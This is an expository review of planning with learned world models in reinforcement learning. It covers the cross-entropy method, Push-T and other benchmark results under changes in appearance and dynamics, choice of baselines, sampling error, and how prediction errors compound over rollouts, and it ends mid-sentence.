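# Planning with learned world models in changed environments, and the effect of training the model and the planner together

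## How an agent plans with a learned world model

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns to act from the rewards that follow its actions. Many agents learn only a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes directly to what it does. Others learn a world model, a function that predicts the next state of the environment, and sometimes the reward, from the current state and an action. An agent with a world model can compare the predicted outcomes of several courses of action before it takes any of them. In the 1960s and 1970s, control engineers guided decisions with predictive models, mostly equations or simulators built by hand (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026, *stable-worldmodel*). Neural networks now learn such models from recorded data, including video.

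*Understanding Decision-Time vs. Background Planning in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Alver and Precup, 2022) cites a long-standing argument that agents need a learned model to cope with changing tasks, because a model lets them replan quickly. In practice, agents that plan with a learned model often lose much of their performance when the test environment differs slightly from the training environment. One proposed remedy is joint training, which updates the world model with a signal from the planner or policy that uses it.

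### The decision problem

The standard description of the agent's problem is the Markov decision process. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function $M(s' \mid s, a)$ that gives the probability of each next state $s'$, a reward function $R(s, a)$, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ that is at least 0 and less than 1. "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action.

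A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its quality is the expected return, where the return of a trajectory is the discounted sum of its rewards:

$$\sum_{t} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$$

The discount factor sets how much the future counts. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the expected return from that state onward, and the value of an action there is

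$$Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

An agent with the correct $Q$ for the best possible policy would not need to look ahead, because it could take the action with the highest value. Planning is a way to choose good actions without that function.

Most agents receive only observations of the state. For example, an agent with a camera receives an image and has to work out from it where things are. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) represents this with an observation function, which maps the underlying state to what the agent receives.

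### The encoder, the predictor and the prediction loss

A world model for images usually has two parts. An encoder turns each observation $o_t$ into a latent state $z_t$, a compact vector. A predictor then maps a latent state and an action to the next latent state. In the notation of Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a world model that recurs in this literature:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

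LeWorldModel compresses an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 192 numbers. It learns from recorded sequences of images and actions, without rewards. The prediction loss is the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the image that actually came next:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2$$

Training with this loss alone can lead to collapse, where the encoder maps every image to the same vector, making every prediction perfect but useless. LeWorldModel prevents this with a second loss term that pushes the latent states toward a Gaussian distribution. DINO-WM, another common baseline, avoids it by keeping a pretrained image encoder frozen and training only the predictor.

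Other world models output a probability distribution over next states. According to Wei and colleagues, researchers usually train these models to maximize the likelihood of the recorded transitions. In both cases, training optimizes accuracy on recorded data, and the loss does not depend on the planner that will later use the model. LeWorldModel updates its encoder and predictor together, but this is not joint training in the sense above, because neither receives a training signal from a planner or policy.

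During training, the predictor starts each prediction from encodings of real images. To predict several steps ahead during planning, it has to take its own outputs as inputs. The resulting sequence of predicted states is called a rollout.

### One planning decision, step by step

Each time it must choose an action, a planner searches over action sequences and scores each one by rolling it out in the world model. For example, in Push-T, a two-dimensional benchmark, the agent is a dot that must push a T-shaped block into the configuration shown in a goal image. In the stable-worldmodel experiments, Maes and colleagues take the starting image and the goal image from the same recorded trajectory, 25 environment steps apart, so that the goal is reachable, and allow the agent 50 steps to get there. One step of the world model spans five environment steps. The planner is the cross-entropy method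 (CEM).

1. Encode. The encoder turns the current image into a latent state $z_1$ and the goal image into a latent state $z_g$.
2. Sample. CEM draws 300 candidate action sequences from a Gaussian distribution, which at first has mean zero and standard deviation 1. Each candidate is five model steps long and so covers 25 environment steps.
3. Roll out. For each candidate, the predictor computes the latent state after the first model step, takes that output as its next input, and continues to the fifth.
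4. Score. The cost of a candidate is the squared distance $\lVert \hat{z}_T - z_g \rVert^2$ between its last predicted latent state and the goal's.
5. Refit. CEM keeps the 30 cheapest candidates, the elites, and sets the mean and standard deviation of the Gaussian to theirs. It then samples again from the new distribution. Steps 2 to 5 run 30 times, and the distribution narrows as the elites come to resemble each other.
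6. Execute. The agent carries out the final mean, all 25 environment steps of it.
7. Replan. The agent takes a new image and starts again from step 1.

Each decision therefore involves 9,000 rollouts and 45,000 predicted transitions, and an episode allows at most two decisions. The world model's parameters stay fixed throughout.

CEM has weaknesses even when the model is perfect. The LeWorldModel paper (Maes et al.) notes that CEM may settle on a suboptimal plan and that it copes badly with large action spaces. More important for what follows, *Supervise What Decides Success* (2026) stresses that CEM ranks the candidates by latent distance alone. A plan's true outcome does not influence the search until the agent acts.

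The costs do not have to be accurate, however, as long as they put the candidates in the right order. If every cost doubled, CEM would keep the same 30 elites. Alver and Precup formalize this idea for policies. They call a model "performance-resembling" with respect to a set of policies if, for any two of them, the one that does at least as well in the model also does at least as well in the real environment. Each policy added to the set adds comparisons that the model must get right, so fewer models qualify. By analogy, a planner that compares thousands of candidates needs a model that gets a large number of comparisons right.

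In model predictive control (MPC), an agent plans over a limited horizon, executes the first part of the plan and then plans again. Variants differ in how much of the plan the agent executes before replanning. The planner in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) also uses CEM and a goal image, but it replans after every action. This requires far more computation per episode but gives the agent new information for each decision. A longer horizon lets the planner consider later outcomes, but more prediction error accumulates. In the Push-T setting, half of the episode passes before the agent can use a new image to correct its plan, so poor results there may be partly due to infrequent replanning as well as to the world model.

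Other planners use gradients or tree search. Gradient-based planning repeatedly adjusts an action sequence in the direction that lowers its predicted cost, so the predictor must be differentiable. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) studies this method. Monte Carlo tree search, used in DeepMind's game-playing agent MuZero, grows a tree of possible futures one action at a time and spends most of its computation on the branches that look best so far.

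### Three kinds of agent

The Push-T agent does what Alver and Precup call decision-time planning. In this kind of planning, an agent computes an action for its current state, starting from that state, and usually discards the intermediate estimates afterwards. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) names MuZero and PlaNet, an agent that plans from images, as notable examples.

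An agent can also use its world model entirely in advance, before it has to choose actions. In background planning, as Alver and Precup describe it, the agent uses simulated experience from the model to improve a stored value estimate, often across many states at once, and later chooses actions by quickly querying that estimate. The Dreamer family of agents applies this idea to policies by training them on rollouts from the world model. The result, called an imagination-trained policy, chooses actions without search or further rollouts, but if it takes latent states as input, it still depends on the encoder that produces them.

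A model-free policy uses no world model at any stage and learns from real experience or recordings. One of the model-free baselines on Push-T is goal-conditioned behavioural cloning, which trains a network to output the action an expert took, given the current image and the goal image. The loss is the squared difference between the network's action and the expert's. At test time, each action takes one pass through the network.

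| | World model in training | World model at test time | How the agent chooses an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-time planner | Learned from data | Rolled out for every candidate | Search |
| Imagination-trained policy | Source of practice data | No rollouts; the encoder may remain | Direct mapping |
| Model-free policy | None | None | Direct mapping |

Some systems fall between these types. TD-MPC2, for instance, learns a dynamics model, a reward predictor, a value function and a policy together, then uses the value function to help it plan at test time. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a broader characterization of planning, under which an agent can plan without an explicit world model. Here, a planner always searches over the rollouts of an explicit world model. Much of the evidence on joint training comes from imagination-trained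 policies. Although these policies and planners both count as "model-based", results about one do not automatically apply to the other.

### What can change in the environment

Researchers often describe a family of related environments as a contextual Markov decision process, in which an extra variable, the context, selects the version. According to *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024), the context can influence rewards, observations, transitions and starting states. It is useful to separate five kinds of change when comparing agents.

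| Change | What differs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | The observation function | Push-T with a different background colour |
| Dynamics | The transition function | Stronger gravity or lower friction |
| Layout | The arrangement of the scene, and with it the possible moves or starting states | Two rooms with the connecting door in a new place |
| Goal | The target that the agent receives as input | A new target position for the T-shaped block |
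| Reward | The reward function itself | A walking robot that now also pays a penalty for energy use |

Formally, a new goal is a special case of a new reward. In practice, the two differ because an agent normally receives its goal as an input but may learn of a change in the reward function only from the rewards it collects.

Studies tend to isolate one kind of change. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) varies physical properties such as gravity and friction and keeps the reward function fixed. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) separates parameters that affect the transitions, such as friction and mass, from parameters that specify a task through the reward. A single setting can change both appearance and dynamics. In Push-T, for example, a larger agent looks different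 and also touches the block at different points. The stable-worldmodel platform applies such settings at the start of an episode and keeps them constant until it ends, so Maes and colleagues can attribute a failure to a lasting change rather than to noise in individual frames.

A change in appearance affects how all three kinds of agent process the image. If the encoder maps a recoloured scene to the wrong latent state, all of the planner's rollouts start from that wrong state, and the goal's latent state may also be wrong. A policy doesn't use rollouts, but it can still choose the wrong action because it maps the unfamiliar input directly to an action.

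The agents differ more when the dynamics change. Suppose the Push-T block slides less easily than it did in training. The planner's predictor then overestimates how far each push will move the block, so the agent stops short. The next image shows the shortfall, but the agent makes its second plan with the same biased predictor. A policy makes no such predictions at test time, but its choices still reflect the old physics, which an imagination-trained policy learned from the world model and a model-free policy learned from real data. Either kind of policy can at least respond to a new image at every step.

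An agent whose training data always had a door in one place will have trouble when the door is moved. The planner may roll out paths through what is now a wall, and a policy may head for the old opening.

In principle, a planner can handle a new goal without any change to the model, by encoding the new goal image and searching again. A policy can handle a new goal without retraining only if it was trained with goals as an input. When the reward changes, a designer can quickly replace a planner's hand-written cost function, but a learned reward predictor continues to score plans by the old reward. Both kinds of policy need further training, though a policy trained in imagination can get it inside the world model if someone supplies the new reward function.

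### Zero-shot tests and further learning

A test is zero-shot if the agent faces the changed environment without any further training there. Kirk and colleagues use a strict definition that excludes any additional training in the test environments or on data from them, which rules out domain adaptation and many forms of meta-learning. In transfer learning, by contrast, the agent generally receives some extra training in the new environment. An agent that recovers after 10,000 practice steps in the new environment has shown that it can adapt with more training, which is different from zero-shot success.

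An MPC agent that replans is still zero-shot, because it uses each new observation as the starting point of a search and leaves its encoder and predictor unchanged. Test-time adaptation violates the zero-shot condition, since it updates the world model during deployment from the transitions that the agent observes. A fair comparison between a planner and a policy lets either both or neither learn during deployment.

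Zero-shot tests also vary in difficulty. In the standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of games with computer-generated levels, agents train on 200 levels and are tested on the full range, so the new levels come from the same generator as the training levels. Other tests use conditions outside the training distribution, such as a colour or friction value that never occurred in training.

Researchers often report the result as a generalisation gap, the difference between performance in training and in test conditions. A small gap is a good result only if the agent could do the task in training. Kirk and colleagues caution that the gap can mislead on its own, because a system that performs at chance in both conditions has a gap of zero.

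## How much performance planners lose after small changes

Comparing two runs that differ only in one change gives a fair measure of how much performance a planner loses because of that change. The Push-T tests that Maes and colleagues ran on their stable-worldmodel platform allow such comparisons. However, the most striking figures from these tests combine the effects of a changed environment and of unfamiliar start and goal states.

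### Expert states, random-policy states and single changes

The researchers trained every model on the same recorded expert trajectories and planned with the procedure described above. Besides LeWorldModel and DINO-WM, they tested PLDM (Planning with a Latent Dynamics Model), which also learns its encoder and predictor together but needs several extra loss terms to prevent collapse.

With start and goal images from the expert data, LeWorldModel succeeded on 94% of 50 trajectories, DINO-WM on 92%, PLDM on 78% and TD-MPC2 on only 12%. Maes and colleagues suspect that TD-MPC2 chose actions unlike any in the recordings, for which its predictions were wrong. TD-MPC2 matched or beat a model-free baseline on most of nine simulated control tasks when it could collect its own data during training, so the low score isn't due to a faulty implementation. TD-MPC2 was not included in the harder Push-T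 tests.

For the next test, the researchers kept the physics and colours the same as in training but took the start and goal images from the trajectories of a policy that acted at random. LeWorldModel and PLDM both fell to 50.8%, and DINO-WM fell to 20.0%. A random policy leaves the agent and the block in arrangements that an expert rarely produces.

Planning can also suffer within the expert data, in areas the data covers sparsely. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) divides the Push-T workspace into an 8 by 8 grid and counts how often the block's centre falls in each cell of the training data. Planning success was about 18 percentage points higher in the well-covered cells than in the sparse ones, although the interval is wide, from 2 to 39 points.

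Finally, Maes and colleagues kept the random-policy states and changed one property of the scene at a time. The "anchor" in the table is a green T drawn on the canvas. In this version of the task, the goal image sets the target and the anchor is only a visual reference, so changing its colour or position does not change the task.

| What changed | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
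| Nothing (expert states) | 94% | 78% | 92% |
| Nothing (random-policy states) | 50.8% | 50.8% | 20.0% |
| Anchor colour | 14% | 10% | 20% |
| Agent colour | 12% | 8% | 18% |
| Block colour | 22% | 18% | 18% |
| Canvas colour | 6% | 6% | 10% |
| Anchor size | 26% | 18% | 14% |
| Agent size | 22% | 18% | 4% |
| Block size | 20% | 18% | 16% |
| Anchor angle | 20% | 24% | 12% |
| Agent angle | 14% | 22% | 12% |
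| Anchor position | 32% | 18% | 4% |
| Agent shape | 26% | 52% | 18% |
| Block shape | 12% | 14% | 8% |
| Agent velocity | 16% | 16% | 14% |

### Choosing the baseline

*stable-worldmodel-v1* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) reported the same 13 single-change scores for DINO-WM in February, three months before this table appeared. It also gave a score of 94% for the unmodified environment. Relative to that score, changing the agent's colour lowers DINO-WM's score by 76 points.

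The May paper specifies that the single-change scores come from random-policy states, and the February scores are identical to them. The baseline for them is therefore DINO-WM's score on random-policy states with nothing changed, which was 12% in the February version and 20% in the May version, rather than the 94%, which comes from expert states. Against the 20% baseline, the new agent colour lowers the score by 2 points.

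Averaging the 13 single-change scores gives a rough division of each model's total loss:

| | Loss from expert to random-policy states | Further loss from one change, on average |
|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 43 points | 32 points |
| PLDM | 27 points | 32 points |
| DINO-WM | 72 points | 7 points |

DINO-WM loses most of its performance because of the new states. LeWorldModel and PLDM also lose a great deal when only one thing changes, even if it is just colour. Both fall from 50.8% to much lower averages over the four colour rows, 13.5% for LeWorldModel and 10.5% for PLDM.

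DINO-WM's small further loss is not evidence of robustness, because a model that starts at 20% has at most 20 points to lose. It may have even less to lose, since the block may hardly need to move in some episodes and random actions could succeed there. Maes and colleagues do not report how often random actions succeed from these states. Showing robustness requires a baseline well above the score of random actions, measured with the same model and planner on the same start and goal states.

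The agent-angle row of the table is hard to explain. The default agent in Push-T is a circle, so turning it should change neither the image nor the physics, yet LeWorldModel scored 14% and PLDM scored 22%. The single-change runs may differ from the unmodified run in some other way, in which case each change lowers the score by less than the table suggests. A fault that lowers every score seems unlikely, since PLDM kept its full score (52%) when the agent's shape changed. Still, the colour results would be weaker evidence if no other test supported them.

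### Sampling error

The May paper does not state how many episodes were used for each single-change score. All 39 of these scores are multiples of 2%, as they would be with 50 episodes per score. The 50.8% score of LeWorldModel and PLDM is not a multiple of 2%, but it matches 130 successes in 256 episodes. Maes and colleagues used 256 episodes for another analysis of the same states.

With $n$ independent episodes and a true success rate $p$, the standard error of the measured rate is

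$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

A 20% score from 50 episodes has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points and a 95% interval from about 11% to 33%. A 50.8% score from 256 episodes has a standard error of 3.1 points.

If these episode counts are right, chance cannot explain LeWorldModel's fall from 50.8% to 12% after the agent changes colour. The 39-point drop is about seven times its standard error. But differences of a few points between rows mean little. For example, the table does not establish whether LeWorldModel performs better with a resized anchor (26%) than with a resized block (20%).

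For DINO-WM, even the average loss of 7 points is little more than one standard error, because the 20% baseline is itself uncertain. Its two lowest scores, 4% for agent size and for anchor position, are about two and a half standard errors below 20%. That would be notable in a single test, but a score that low is more likely to appear by chance among 13 rows. The difference between the two baselines, 12% and 20%, could also be due to chance if both were measured over 50 episodes.

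### Distractors, background colours and prediction error

In another test, Maes and colleagues placed solid squares at random locations in the image. A few squares had little effect on any of the models they tested, but performance fell quickly as more were added. Part of this decline may come from squares covering the block or the agent, which removes information any controller would need, rather than from the images being unfamiliar.

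A test of background colours gives clearer evidence because the original white background serves as a control, so the result does not depend on the baseline in the table. Maes and colleagues varied the hue and intensity of LeWorldModel's background around the colour wheel, with white at the centre. Success stayed high near white and for greens, but collapsed for stronger reds, blues and purples. They attribute the tolerance of green to the green anchor that appears in every training image, and suggest that the model relies on particular contrasts between background and foreground instead of the geometry of the task.

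One might expect the failed plans to be the ones with the largest prediction errors. To check this, the researchers ran LeWorldModel and PLDM on 256 trajectories in each of four conditions:

- expert trajectories from the training data
- expert trajectories held out of training
- random-policy trajectories
- random-policy trajectories with all properties of the scene changed together

The mean squared prediction error per trajectory generally rose as conditions moved away from the training data. Within each condition, though, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a low error did not guarantee success.

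Maes and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar inputs cause the failures more than the size of the prediction error does. But prediction errors could also explain their data, because an error averaged over a whole trajectory and every latent dimension can be small even when the model is badly wrong about the few quantities that matter, such as the position of the block. The average also doesn't show whether the model ranks the candidate plans correctly, which is all that CEM requires.

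Results from *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* support the same conclusion. In the sparse cells of the Push-T grid, planning success started at 80%, rose by about 9 points after one more epoch of training, and then fell slightly, while one-step prediction error fell throughout. Average prediction error is therefore a poor substitute for running the planner, in both familiar and changed environments.

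### How much infrequent replanning contributes

In all of these Push-T tests, the agent executed its whole 25-step plan before replanning, so it might have lost less performance if it had replanned more often. However, frequent replanning does not reliably prevent failure. *Stuck in Place* (Lee, Lee and Choi, 2026) tested a gradient-descent planner on Push-T and on PushObj, a variant with blocks of other shapes. The agent replanned after every five environment steps and could do so up to 30 times. The paper counted an episode as stalled if the block stayed almost still over the last third of the replanning steps.

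In two familiar settings and two with unseen block shapes, at least 97% of the failures were stalls, in which the model kept predicting progress while the block stayed in place. When CEM replaced gradient descent, the agent moved around more, but the block still stayed in place in 90% to 99% of the failures in the three settings for which Lee and colleagues report this figure.

These stalls are another reason to measure the unmodified environment first. Stalls are also the main kind of failure with familiar blocks, so a researcher who examined only the unseen shapes could easily attribute every stall to the new shape. The change may make stalls more frequent, but only that increase is an effect of the change.

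### A more favourable result for DINO-WM

In *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026) applied similar single changes on the same platform. They compared LeWorldModel and DINO-WM with their own object-centric world model, SlotContrast-WM, whose encoder represents the image as a few vectors called slots. Ideally, each slot describes one object.

Nazirjonov and colleagues trained each model on a single rendering of the scene. At test time, they ran CEM with the same settings as the stable-worldmodel study, including executing each 25-step plan in full, so differences in planning do not explain differences between the two studies' results. They used 50 goals and averaged over three random seeds.

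On unmodified Push-T, SlotContrast-WM succeeded in 84.7% of episodes, compared with 2% for random actions. With recoloured objects, SlotContrast-WM kept the highest success rate, DINO-WM declined moderately and LeWorldModel collapsed. A new background colour lowered all three models' success rates, LeWorldModel's the most. All three did poorly with new object shapes, which change how the agent and the block make contact as well as how they look.

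This agrees with the stable-worldmodel table once DINO-WM's results there are compared with the right baseline. In both studies, colour changes reduce LeWorldModel's performance far more than DINO-WM's. This agreement makes it less likely that LeWorldModel's losses in the table come from an oddity in the single-change runs.

The second environment was OGBench-Cube, where a simulated robot arm has to move a cube to a target position. The changes were often small, such as turning the camera by 5 degrees or changing the cube's size from 20 mm to 12 or 28 mm. DINO-WM and SlotContrast-WM stayed close to their normal success rates under every change. LeWorldModel tolerated new object colours and cube sizes fairly well, but a new background colour or camera angle lowered its success rate to near that of random actions.

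That level is high in this environment. Random actions succeed in 48% of episodes, because the test requires only that the cube end up within 4 cm of its target and ignores where the arm finishes. If the score of random actions is $c$ and the score of a planner is $s$, the planner's share of the available room above chance is

$$\frac{s - c}{1 - c}$$

SlotContrast-WM scored 72.7% on the unmodified task, about 47% of the way from random actions' score to a perfect score. It could lose only 25 points before doing no better than random actions.

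The same compression applies to DINO-WM. Maes and colleagues measured 86% for it on this task, and a fall to 76% would look mild but would remove about a quarter of its advantage over chance. With 150 episodes per condition, a fall of 8 points is about the smallest the test can detect. "Close to normal" therefore rules out a collapse in DINO-WM, since the test did detect one in LeWorldModel, but a moderate loss is still possible.

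Nazirjonov and colleagues suggest that pretrained visual features are the main source of the robustness to appearance changes. DINO-WM and SlotContrast-WM both use frozen image encoders that were pretrained on other data, whereas LeWorldModel learned its encoder from one rendering of one task. This is plausible, but the three models also differ in their predictors and the form of their latent states. A firmer test would compare the two kinds of encoder within one architecture. Neither study includes a model-free policy in its tests of single changes, so the results also do not show how planners compare with policies.

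### Changes in mass, friction and damping

The tests so far mostly change what the agent sees. Stable-worldmodel can also change mass and friction, but the Push-T table doesn't include results for either. Several other studies from 2026 change the dynamics directly. Two of them also report scores for the unmodified environment, and their results are very different.

*AdaJEPA* (Wang, Bounou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form of test-time adaptation but also reports results for the model without it. In PointMaze, the test environment, the agent steers a point through a maze by applying forces to it. The planner replanned every five environment steps, up to 20 times. Each of two search methods ran for 150 episodes per condition.

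| Dynamics in PointMaze | Gradient-based planner | CEM |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 82.7% | 84.0% |
| Mass reduced to one fifth | 77.3% | 82.0% |
| Damping increased twentyfold | 77.3% | 76.0% |

The losses range from 2 to 8 points, and none is clearly larger than the sampling error, even though a twentyfold increase in damping is a large physical change. Wang and colleagues suggest that the predictor may infer the new dynamics from its input, which contains the last three frames. The task may also tolerate prediction errors, since a point that moves more slowly than predicted can still head in the right direction, and the agent soon gets a new image it can use to correct its course.

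On maze layouts that were absent from training, the success rates were 53.3% and 49.3%. These rates do not show how much the new layouts reduced performance, because Wang and colleagues give no score for this model on the 25 mazes it was trained on. The 82.7% and 84.0% in the table come from a different model, so they cannot be used for the comparison.

*JEPA-TTT* (2026) reports that a frozen model scores 0.080 and 0.127 after two dynamics changes in Push-T, and 0.557 after a change in a navigation task with two rooms. These scores show how poorly the model performs after each change, but measuring how much performance it lost would also require its score without the change.

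*Few-Shot Residual Adaptation of Pretrained Latent World Models* (Suliga, Vanjani and colleagues, 2026) does provide that baseline, and the planner lost almost all of its performance. A robot arm had to push a box forward to a marker without turning it by more than about 25 degrees. In one condition, a weight hidden in the box moved its centre of mass to the right without changing how the scene looked. In the other, the researchers put a cloth under half of the track, so that friction differed between the two sides of the box.

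| Condition | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 85.3% | 86.7% |
| Shifted centre of mass | 0% | 0% |
| Uneven friction | Not tested | 3.3% |

Each simulated score comes from 150 runs and each real-robot score from 30, so the 3.3% is a single success. Even with only 30 runs on the real robot, zero successes make a true success rate much above 10% unlikely. Because the weight was hidden, a changed appearance can't have caused the drop in that condition. A model-free policy in the same simulation fell from 96% to 0%, so the collapse is not limited to planning.

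The task may explain why this planner did so much worse than the one in PointMaze. A push that used to move the box straight ahead now also turns it, and a box that has turned too far counts as a failure even if it reaches the marker. The planner also looked only one step ahead, so it could not account for the later benefit of a corrective push. Replanning frequency does not explain the difference, because the planner chose a new action at every step.

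## How a small change becomes a large prediction error

The size of a change in the environment is a poor guide to how much it harms planning. A twentyfold increase in damping hardly affected the PointMaze planner, while a weight hidden in a box made another planner fail every time. The harm depends largely on which part of the world model the change makes wrong, and on how the error grows as the model takes its own predictions as inputs.

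### Where the error enters

According to Wang and colleagues, visual changes misalign the encoder, and changes in friction, mass or contact misalign the predictor. After a visual change, the predictor starts from a latent state unlike those it was trained on. After a physical change, it predicts the wrong next state from a correct encoding.

An encoding error affects every candidate plan, whereas an error about the block's friction affects only the candidates that touch the block.

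The kind of change is not always enough to tell which part of the model causes the error. Wang and colleagues updated different parts of their model during deployment and compared the gains. For new block shapes, updating only the predictor worked about as well as updating both the predictor and the encoder, so most of the error seems to come from the predictor even though the block looks different. For visual changes and new maze layouts, updating only the predictor helped less. A new maze changes which moves are possible, but it also gives the encoder an unfamiliar image.

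Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, isolated the encoder's contribution to prediction error. They kept the state of the Push-T simulator fixed and recoloured only the target image, whose encoding LeWorldModel has to predict. The prediction could not change, so any difference in error had to come from the encoding of the target. With the amount of pixel change held equal, recolouring the block in the agent's familiar blue produced a larger error than recolouring it in an unfamiliar orange in 233 of 256 episodes.

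Maes and colleagues found less sensitivity to colour when they abruptly changed an object's colour mid-trajectory. LeWorldModel's error rose slightly but not significantly, whereas it spiked clearly when objects were moved to random places. The results are compatible, since a small effect can miss statistical significance and the effect depends on the colour chosen.

Models with frozen, pretrained encoders also respond to colour. In one of Hristov and colleagues' comparisons, a new hue raised DINO-WM's latent error by 0.050 and a wrong action raised it by 0.003, each relative to its own baseline. Yet Nazirjonov and colleagues found that DINO-WM's planning performance declined only moderately when objects were recoloured, so a larger latent error does not necessarily ruin the plans.

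The Push-T tests already showed that a small latent error does not guarantee good plans, and a lasting colour change offers one explanation. Let $\delta_t$ be the amount by which a new colour shifts the encoding at time $t$. The one-step error is then

$$\lVert \mathrm{pred}(z_t + \delta_t, a_t) - (z_{t+1} + \delta_{t+1}) \rVert$$

If the new colour shifts every encoding by the same amount and the predictor carries that shift forward unchanged, the shift cancels out of the prediction error. It also cancels out of the planner's cost if the goal image has the same new colour. The colour does harm when the shift varies with the positions of the objects, or when the predictor responds to it as it would to a physical difference. In the second case, the error may still be small if the colour distorts the predicted and actual encodings in similar ways.

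Hristov and colleagues found that shifting the hue throughout each clip of interacting objects lowered the mean error of V-JEPA2-L, a general video model. The test differs from planning because the model's encoder sees the whole clip, including the frames to be predicted. The result still shows that a low error doesn't guarantee that the model has interpreted the scene correctly.

### How the error grows over a rollout

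For example, a world model might predict that a quantity $x$ stays constant, as it did in training, while in the changed environment $x$ grows by 5% at every step. Starting from $x = 1$, the values of $x$ in the model's rollout and in the environment diverge as follows.

| Steps ahead | Predicted $x$ | Actual $x$ | Gap, relative to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.05 | 5% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.28 | 28% |
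| 10 | 1 | 1.63 | 63% |
| 25 | 1 | 3.39 | 239% |

Each step adds an error of 5% and also enlarges the gap left by earlier steps, so after 25 steps the gap is almost twice the 125% you would get by adding 25 errors of 5%.

The general rule needs two quantities. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error the model makes in one step, and let $L$ be the Lipschitz constant of the environment, the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Write $f$ for the true step, $\hat{f}$ for the model's step and $g_h$ for the gap after $h$ steps. Then

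$$g_{h+1} = \lVert f(x_h) - \hat{f}(\hat{x}_h) \rVert \le \lVert f(x_h) - f(\hat{x}_h) \rVert + \lVert f(\hat{x}_h) - \hat{f}(\hat{x}_h) \rVert \le L g_h + \epsilon$$

Starting from a gap of zero and applying this $H$ times gives

$$g_H \le \epsilon \, \frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth, following earlier work by Asadi and colleagues. The worked example reaches the bound exactly, with $L = 1.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$.

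The bound on the gap depends strongly on $L$. With a one-step error of 0.01, the gap after 25 steps is at most 0.09 if $L = 0.9$, 0.25 if $L = 1$ and 4.7 if $L = 1.2$. This may partly explain why the planners performed so differently in PointMaze and the box-pushing task. In PointMaze, damping shrinks errors in velocity over time. When an agent pushes a box off-centre, a small turn of the box shifts the point of contact and can lead to a larger turn.

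The second term of the derivation measures the model's error at $\hat{x}_h$, a state that the model itself predicted and that may be unlike anything in the training data. According to *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning*, gradient-based planners fail partly because the action sequences they try drive the model into latent states it never encountered in training, where its errors are larger to begin with. A one-step error measured on recorded data can therefore be much smaller than the $\epsilon$ that applies during planning.

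The design of the model also affects how fast the error grows. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) uses a model that predicts the change in the state at each step and applies layer normalization, which rescales the network's internal features to a fixed size. This limits the size of each predicted change, so the predicted state can drift at most linearly with the number of steps. The rollout therefore cannot diverge exponentially, but it can still be inaccurate.

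*SkyJEPA* (2026), a study of quadrotor control, separates accumulated error from one-step error by dividing the error of a rollout by the error of predictions that each start from the true state. A ratio above 1 means that feeding the model its own outputs added error. At long horizons, the study's latent model had a lower ratio than the baseline.

### What a new observation corrects

In MPC, the agent regularly replaces its predicted state with an encoding of what it observes. Suppose the agent in the worked example observes $x$ every five steps. After 20 steps, it observes 2.65 and starts a new rollout from there. Five steps later, the true value is 3.39 and the prediction is still 2.65, a gap of 0.73 instead of the 2.39 it would be without new observations. The gap never exceeds 28% of the last observed value.

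The prediction rule stays wrong, however, so the error immediately starts to grow again. Replanning also does not shorten the rollouts the planner uses to compare candidate plans. The planner that Wang and colleagues used looks 25 steps ahead and executes five. In the worked example, this planner would act on predictions that are at most 28% off, but it would choose among plans using predicted final states that are 239% off.

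A new image does not remove an encoding error either, because it has the same unfamiliar colour as the last one. Replanning also cannot undo a mistake that has already ended the task, such as turning the box too far. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists regularly returning to observed evidence as one of several useful ways to limit the accumulation of errors, but concludes that none of them eliminates the problem.

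### When the planner and the training use different rollouts

Prediction errors can also grow in an unchanged environment if the planner runs the model differently from how it was run in training. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *Rollout-Decoded Reconstruction for Long-Horizon Prediction in Latent World Models*, tested this on two control tasks, swinging up a pendulum and swinging up a pole on a cart. Their world models have a recurrent state, an internal memory that passes from one prediction step to the next. Training rollouts kept this memory. At test time, Shah and Shrestha compared a planner that also kept it with one that reset it at every step, which is common in practice.

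They also compared two ways of training. Their models include a decoder, which turns latent states back into predicted observations. Standard training shows the decoder only latent states that come from a real observation or lie one prediction step away from one. In planning, the decoder receives latent states from much further along a rollout. Rollout-decoded reconstruction (RDR) closes this gap by running the model freely from an encoded observation for $K$ steps during training, decoding each predicted latent state and penalizing its distance from the true observation $u$:

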